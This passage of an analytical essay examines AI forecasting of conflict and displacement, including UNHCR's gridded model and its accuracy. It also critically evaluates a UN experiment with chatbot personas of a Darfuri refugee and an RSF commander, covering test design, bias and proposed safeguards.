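Many models give a probability, which can be well calibrated without being much use as a trigger for payouts. If a model gives a 50 per cent chance of conflict and conflict follows half the time, the model is well calibrated, but half the payouts an agency makes at that threshold will be for conflicts that don't happen. The Centre thought probabilities might be more useful for general planning, but found that researchers seldom tested properly whether they matched what happened.

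This evidence is from 2022, and the Centre did not rule out progress. It recommended predicting changes in conflict and its effects on people, and adding local data and human forecasters. Albrecht's paper, published a year later, lists several academic systems, including one that forecasts violence in 55-by-55-kilometre squares across Africa. It describes what these systems do and who funds them, but gives no error rates that would overturn the Centre's conclusion.

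### UNHCR's 2026 displacement model

UNHCR's model, described in *Modelling Gridded Forced Displacement Across Africa*, addresses some of these objections by predicting how many people will flee instead of where fighting will occur. UNHCR divided the 25 countries into about 6,200 squares, each roughly 55 kilometres across, and counted the refugees who left each square each month from January 2010 to September 2025. It added about 180 variables on conflict, climate, food, population and government. For one, three and six months ahead, the model predicts whether each square will have a small (up to 10 people), medium (11 to 500) or large (more than 500) movement.

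The modellers used two kinds of machine learning. Decision trees repeatedly split the data by questions such as whether there was fighting last month, while neural networks detect patterns across neighbouring squares and over time. The trees worked best for small and medium movements, but a weighted combination of all the models did better for large ones.

UNHCR gives the forecasts' accuracy as around 99 per cent for small movements, 85 per cent for medium ones and more than 53 per cent for large ones up to six months ahead. The first figure means very little, because in about 90 per cent of cases nobody left the square, and a naive rule that repeats the last known category does almost as well.

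The results for large movements, which make up less than 0.3 per cent of the data, are more impressive. The combined model's precision-recall score was 0.87 at one month, against 0.53 for the naive rule. At three months the scores were 0.61 and 0.36, and at six months 0.49 and 0.22. So the model adds something to the knowledge that people are already fleeing, but how much is harder to tell because the naive rule is a weak baseline. A fairer test would compare it with a good model trained only on past displacement, which UNHCR did not do. Adding climate data improved the score for large movements by up to 5 per cent, which is useful but modest for a project about climate.

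UNHCR's model also misses more large movements than it falsely predicts. If it catches 53 out of 100, it must raise fewer than 47 false alarms, so more than half of its alarms are right. That is better than the 30 per cent in the invented example, but the model there caught 80 per cent of crises. Compared with that model, UNHCR's is less likely to waste money but more likely to leave people without a warning. UNHCR acknowledges that the model struggles with the events of greatest humanitarian concern. Most surges in displacement last only one to three months, which makes them hard to predict half a year ahead.

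The published scores might overstate how well the models perform, for two reasons. First, the "actual" displacement figures are partly estimates, because UNHCR had to work out which square many refugees had left. Its method was right about 85 per cent of the time where it had to estimate, and 93 per cent overall. Second, the two UNHCR documents differ on which data the modellers used to weight the combined model. The technical document says they used a separate validation set, but the main report says they used the test data. If the main report is right, the combined model had an unfair advantage in the test.

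The model's accuracy also differs between places, much as in the invented example. It is high in Burundi, the Democratic Republic of Congo and South Sudan, where large movements cluster together and there are many past examples to learn from. It is lower in the Lake Chad basin and parts of West Africa, which have fewer past examples. The model leaves out eight other countries in the region, including Liberia and Sierra Leone, because UNHCR lacked displacement data. UNHCR deserves credit for mapping the model's accuracy by square. The registration records also include sex and ethnic group, so UNHCR could test fairness more directly by checking whether the model works equally well for different groups.

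### When to act on an imperfect forecast

The best argument for acting is that waiting has errors too. An agency that ignores forecasts raises no false alarms, but it is late for every crisis. For floods and storms, Wagner and Jaime (2020), in *An Agenda for Expanding Forecast-Based Action to Situations of Conflict*, say that acting on warnings prevents the loss of many more lives and livelihoods than purely reactive aid does. A forecast can therefore be wrong most of the time and still be worth using. In the invented example, the agency pays for 135 alarms and 40 of them are right. If each response costs $C$ and each correct one prevents losses of $B$, acting pays when

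$$40B > 135C, \quad \text{or about} \quad B > 3.4C.$$

Early aid that prevents four dollars of losses for every dollar spent would pass this test even if money spent on false alarms did no good. In practice, that money often does some good, since a poor family can use cash whether or not the flood comes.

But the same arithmetic is unfair to the poorly recorded group. Only 5 of its 24 alarms are correct, so each dollar of early aid has to prevent 4.8 dollars of losses when the alarm is correct. An agency that applied the test separately to each group would help everyone else and refuse this group because its records are bad.

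Critics of conflict forecasting have further reasons for restraint. GESDA's *Predictive peacebuilding* notes that a prediction of war could make people flee, which could raise tensions and help to start the war. A forecast of displacement will look like a false alarm if it prompts early aid that keeps people at home. The Global Center on Cooperative Security warns that conflict prevention could come to depend on surveillance technology from poorly regulated private suppliers. *Seeing is Predicting* (2022), from Oxford's Programme in Comparative Media Law & Policy, responded to the lack of evidence about whether anticipatory action works in violent conflict. This lack of evidence seems to me the strongest objection as a matter of policy, because it makes the benefit $B$ a guess.

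 This is less of a problem for floods and storms, where agencies have more experience of what early aid achieves.

Some organisations use conflict forecasts without letting them release money automatically. Start Network's *User Guidance Package* (2023) advises charities on using forecasting tools when they request money ahead of a conflict, so people still have to make the case. According to EUISS, the EU's security research institute, the EU combines a statistical model with intelligence assessments because the model can't take account of very recent events, such as a new military alliance. Senior officials then choose 10 priority countries from a list of 20. Relying on human judgement brings back the meetings and political bargaining that triggers were meant to avoid, but for conflict it is probably still the better choice as long as the models are poor at predicting new wars.

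How reliable a forecast has to be also depends on what an agency does with it. UNHCR suggests using its one-month forecasts to move emergency supplies closer, its three-month forecasts to hire staff and negotiate access, and its six-month forecasts for work such as repairing boreholes and distributing drought-resistant seed. This is sensible because the least reliable forecasts are used for work that helps even if nobody flees. UNHCR also tells agencies to check the predictions against reports from communities and their own field staff.

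Withholding help because there is no alarm would be much riskier. Where a model is known to be weak, as UNHCR's is around Lake Chad, an agency could set aside some money that local staff can request without an alarm.

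## Whether aid agencies should experiment with simulated refugees

In May 2025 UNU-CPR published an experiment with two AI personas. Amina is a chatbot with a video avatar that answers as a middle-aged refugee in Metche, a crowded camp in eastern Chad for people who fled the war in Darfur. Abdalla answers as a young commander in the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the Sudanese paramilitary group that many of the camp's refugees fled.

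Albrecht (2025) describes the experiment in *Does the United Nations need agents?* and thanks Fournier-Tombs, then head of the programme, for guidance. According to People of Color in Tech's *The UN Has Created AI-Generated Refugees* (2025), the experiment grew out of a class Albrecht taught on AI for conflict prevention. The paper's claims are Albrecht's, and Fournier-Tombs's published views on such personas are more cautious.

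### How the personas work

Any large language model can play a refugee, but it will have little information about a camp like Metche. Albrecht therefore gave each persona its own store of documents. When a user asks a question, the system searches the store for relevant passages and gives them to the model, which writes a reply in the first person. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, according to People of Color in Tech.

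More unusually, AI agents, which Albrecht calls "anthropologist agents", filled the stores by searching for documents and organising them without a person choosing each one. They collected several dozen surveys, reports and articles about refugees or combatants in Chad and Sudan, and a similar number of cultural items, including folklore, religious texts, local news, social media posts and discussions among Sudanese living abroad.

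People in the camps wrote little of this material. As Albrecht acknowledges, internet access in the region is poor, and in Darfur combatants have deliberately destroyed the networks. As a result, much of the online material comes from nearby towns and the diaspora. Language models are also weak in languages with little written text, presumably including Masalit, the language of Metche's main ethnic group.

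### The test

Albrecht asked Amina 20 questions based on four surveys that were not in its store. He marked a reply right if it matched the most common answer among real respondents. For example, 58 per cent of respondents had borrowed money, so "yes" was right. Amina got 16 right, or 80 per cent. It was wrong about its own education, anaemia, measles vaccination and whether its children had gone to school in Sudan in 2023.

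Twenty questions are too few to measure accuracy well. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 58 to 92 per cent, so Amina's true accuracy could be little better than half. Even this range assumes the questions are independent, but several overlap. Two are about whether most refugees are women and children, and three are about dependence on food aid. Amina correctly answered all eight questions from the Norwegian Refugee Council's material, but only eight of the other twelve.

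The questions also favoured a persona that always agrees. Twelve were yes-or-no questions, and the most common answer to ten of these was "yes". A program that printed "yes" every time would have got ten right, while Amina got eight. Amina never answered "no", and it answered "yes" to both questions where "no" was correct.

Albrecht marked some answers generously. Amina named three of the four options when asked which dangers it had met on the journey to Chad, and Albrecht counted this as right because it included physical assault, which 36 per cent of refugees had reported. Albrecht also accepted "education" over nutrition and medical care as the biggest challenge for children, because 83 per cent of children had no access to school, but that figure doesn't show that families worry more about school than about food. The marking was harsh on anaemia, where Amina replied that it had no diagnosis.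 Many real refugees would say the same, since diagnosing anaemia takes a blood test.

Two of the surveys, which supplied seven of the questions, date from 2021, so they describe people who came to Chad before the present war. Amina told a reporter that it had fled Sudan in June 2023, according to 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees*. Three of Amina's four wrong answers were to those seven questions. Some of those answers might be right for more recent arrivals, but the test cannot show this.

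The measles answer shows how a plausible reply could mislead an agency. Amina answered that it did not know whether it had been vaccinated and that the camp had no proper health system. But Albrecht's notes cite a Médecins Sans Frontières article about how people in Metche helped build a hospital. An agency that relied on Amina might send a second medical team when the camp needed something else.

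Scoring against the majority answer also hides the differences between refugees, because a persona that always gave that answer would get full marks in Albrecht's test. If an agency asked a hundred copies of Amina the borrowing question, all of them might say yes, although 42 per cent of real respondents had not borrowed. Smith (2026) reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that simulated survey respondents in general tend to make some answers look nearly universal and to exaggerate differences between demographic groups.

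Albrecht acknowledges that the sample was small and that Amina might answer the same question differently another time, but prints only one answer per question. Research reviewed in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that models' survey answers can also change with the order and labels of the options. A better test would repeat each question, include more questions whose correct answer is no, and compare Amina's answers with those of an aid worker who had read the same documents.

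### What past surveys cannot show

Even a perfect score would show only that Amina can reproduce what researchers already know. One of its replies was that "nearly 90 per cent" of the refugees were women and children, which sounds more like a UN report than a person in a camp. Leaving a survey out of the document store does not exclude its findings if other documents there repeat them. Albrecht also notes that nobody outside the company knows what was in the language model's training data.

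An agency consults refugees partly to learn things that no report contains yet, for example that a well broke last week or that guards have started demanding money at the gate. Amina, a simulated refugee, cannot find these out. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a polling experiment by Morris, Leff and Enns, suggests how much this matters. Its simulated Americans came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but were off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Models have far more data about American voters than about refugees in Chad. A study in Bangladesh, *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025), found that human answers were rated above those of AI personas in every category it tested.

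Some evidence also favours simulation. Synthetic Users, a vendor, cites an evaluation of 70 survey experiments by Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026). The effects among simulated respondents were too large, but they tracked the real effects about as well as pooled human forecasts did, even for studies published after the model's training data ended. Simulation could therefore help an agency choose between two versions of a leaflet about cholera. The evaluation is weaker evidence that an agency could use a model to find out whether a particular camp has cholera.

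### Abdalla's easy negotiation

Albrecht tested Abdalla with a simulated negotiation over aid convoys to El Fasher, a city in Darfur. Abdalla demanded route plans and said military escorts were essential. It then accepted monitoring by community representatives without soldiers, and finally proposed joint inspection teams of RSF staff and neutral observers.

Albrecht thought this showed the mixture of resistance and conditional cooperation typical of armed groups. But nobody compared the replies with how real RSF commanders negotiate, and some of the replies are hard to believe. Abdalla said that the RSF was committed to protecting civilians, although Human Rights Watch and others have accused it of crimes against humanity. A mediator who practised with Abdalla might be badly unprepared for a commander who lies, makes threats or walks out.

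When the two personas discussed what would make life better in the region, Abdalla agreed with Amina about food, clean water, education and the safety of women. Albrecht called their agreement surprising, but it is less so given that both avatars ran on OpenAI's models, which tend to be polite. The dialogue is therefore poor evidence that refugees and RSF commanders share any common ground.

Personas are still better suited to training than to surveys. Negotiators cannot rehearse with a real commander, and they already practise with colleagues who play the part. An experienced negotiator could judge whether Abdalla was more realistic than a colleague, and a bad rehearsal can be corrected before anyone relies on it.

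### Is a simulated answer better than none?

Albrecht argues that ordinary consultation often works badly. During the 2014–2016 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, interviews were dangerous and too slow to guide the response. Interpreters in aid work are often untrained, and refugees may give misleading answers to outsiders who control their food. A persona would be quick and cheap to consult, so an agency could use it several times during a project. Where a survey is impossible, its answers might be better than no data.

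These are real problems, but Amina has some of them too. Its store contains surveys of refugees, including any misleading answers they gave aid workers. Agencies also have alternatives to surveys besides personas. They can often telephone people in a camp or ask a refugee-led organisation that works there. Staff who need to search old reports quickly can use a search tool that shows its sources. Albrecht mentions one such tool, the Humanitarian Data Insights Project, which lets aid workers query data in ordinary language.

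UNU-CPR presented the personas at a workshop on 15 May 2025. Albrecht (2025) reports the participants' reactions in *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action*. One participant asked why anyone would present refugees as AI creations when millions of real refugees could tell their own stories. Others thought the personas might reinforce staff's biases or "sanitize or downplay real human suffering". Some thought the personas could help aid workers examine their own assumptions before meeting real refugees.

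The objection about real refugees is strongest in a place like Metche, where the UN and charities already work and can talk to people. It is weaker for a town under siege, but the documents in the store are also most likely to be out of date there. Consultation also does more than supply information. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that people have political standing as well as opinions, so they must be able to correct how a model represents them and take part in the resulting decisions. Even *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), which aims to make simulated respondents more accurate, warns against using them in place of public consultation or for high-stakes decisions.

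Fournier-Tombs defended the experiment as a way to prepare for the use of AI agents in humanitarian work. She told 404 Media that organisations everywhere are under pressure to adopt AI and do more with less, and that a company will eventually deploy such agents without any real principles unless the UN has thought about it first. The International Rescue Committee's *How the IRC is using AI to reach more people in crisis* illustrates this pressure, describing AI in 20 of the charity's projects while global aid is falling. *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence* warns that such cuts may lead agencies to put savings ahead of people's ability to challenge or refuse harmful uses of AI.

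This is a good reason to study personas, but it leaves open how to study them. Researchers could have tested them privately with refugees before putting Amina on a public website. Binding UN rules, which Fournier-Tombs called for in 2021, would also restrain a careless contractor more than a workshop would.

Albrecht's account of the aim is harder to reconcile with the paper. Ha (2025) reports in *A United Nations research institute created an AI refugee avatar* that Albrecht said the team was "just playing around with the concept" and was not proposing it as a solution for the UN. But the paper calls personas "a potential game changer" and suggests using Amina's answers to make a quick case to donors about which groups to help first, which would let a chatbot influence who gets aid.

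### Fournier-Tombs's earlier warning

Six months before the experiment came out, Fournier-Tombs wrote about the ethics of AI agents in political deliberation in *An Ethical Grey Zone* (Carnegie Council, 2024). It distinguishes three roles for agents, which can support a discussion between people, take part in it, or replace the people. An agent that supports a discussion might misrepresent someone's view in a summary, and one that takes part might introduce harmful ideas. When "digital twins" deliberate without any humans, people may lose their say in shaping society and the social ties that come from talking to each other.

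The article calls for researchers and policymakers to agree on ethical principles, but does not propose a list. It advises understanding the risks and making deliberate design choices. The conversation between Amina and Abdalla fits the third role in its classification, since no human took part beyond prompting them. Using Amina instead of a survey would come close to that role too.

### The five safeguards

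Albrecht proposes five safeguards for using personas, and the experiment clearly met only one of them.

The first is transparency, which means a user should be able to ask which documents a reply drew on, why someone originally collected the data and how the system organised it. None of Amina's 20 printed replies cites a source, and the paper describes the kinds of document in the store but does not list the documents themselves. Albrecht concedes that even a full list would not show which parts of a reply came from the language model's training.

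The second, explainability, means that the system should set out the steps from its data to its answer in terms a non-specialist can follow. The published conversations contain no such explanation. A model can also produce a convincing explanation that does not match how it reached its answer, so an agency would need to check the explanations against the documents.

Albrecht also recommends starting with pilots. The experiment was consistent with that advice because it was small and no agency based aid on it. However, the paper does not specify what result would have been bad enough to stop the work.

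The fourth recommendation, to integrate personas with existing forecasting tools, was not tried, and it is hard to see how it would act as a safeguard. Albrecht suggests that replicas of people who are about to flee could help a model like UNHCR's Jetson predict where they will go. Invented answers would then enter a forecast that already has gaps in its data, and officials might mistake them for evidence from the field.

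Community control is the most important of the five. Albrecht recommends that refugee-led organisations from Darfur review and approve a persona like Amina and have real power over its development. The paper's acknowledgements name students, an art director and a former Médecins Sans Frontières worker, but no refugee organisation. The workshop speakers listed in United Nations University's *AI agents in humanitarian action* came mainly from UN bodies, aid work, the US military and Meta. The paper does not mention Darfuri refugees approving Amina before it went online.

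Such control would be hard to arrange even with good intentions. No single organisation speaks for everyone in Metche, and a group that depends on an agency for food may not feel free to reject the agency's project. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) also raises the possibility that people who help build such a system come to trust it too much. Refugees would need independent technical advice and the power to shut the persona down.

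Albrecht used invented characters partly because replicas of real people would raise harder questions about consent. But real people wrote the social media and forum posts in the stores, and the paper does not mention asking for their consent. Modelling a persona on one real refugee might not make it accurate either. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports a study in which digital twins failed to reproduce the views of the people they were modelled on.

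### A better test by aid agencies

Aid agencies have since taken up the question of accuracy. In August 2026, UNHCR, UNICEF, the World Bank, the UN Behavioural Science Group and Stanford University launched SimulacraBench, a competition to predict how people answered humanitarian surveys. According to the UN Innovation Network's *SimulacraBench Competition* (2026), its purpose is to validate AI representations of hard-to-reach populations.

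The competition avoids several faults of Amina's test. It uses unpublished answers from four UN survey programmes covering tens of thousands of people in 15 countries. Teams submit their code, and the organisers run it on secure computers and return only a score, so nobody can train a model on the answers or see refugees' personal data. Models also score better if they give well-calibrated probabilities, which Amina's replies did not include.

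The organisers have practical uses in mind, such as estimating how people would have answered questions they skipped, or shortening a survey by finding which questions matter most, none of which requires an avatar that claims to be a refugee. In *Can AI help us hear communities more clearly and efficiently?*, MacLennan, Haupt and colleagues say that AI cannot replace listening to communities, and warn that a confident but wrong model "launders a bad guess into an official-looking number".

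No results appear to be public as of early December 2026. A high score would support using the model to fill gaps in a completed survey, provided that it also works for the groups least likely to answer. It would be much weaker support for cancelling the next survey, because the answers hidden from the model are also from the past. To test whether a model can anticipate new needs, an agency would have to record the model's predictions for a camp and then ask the people who live there.
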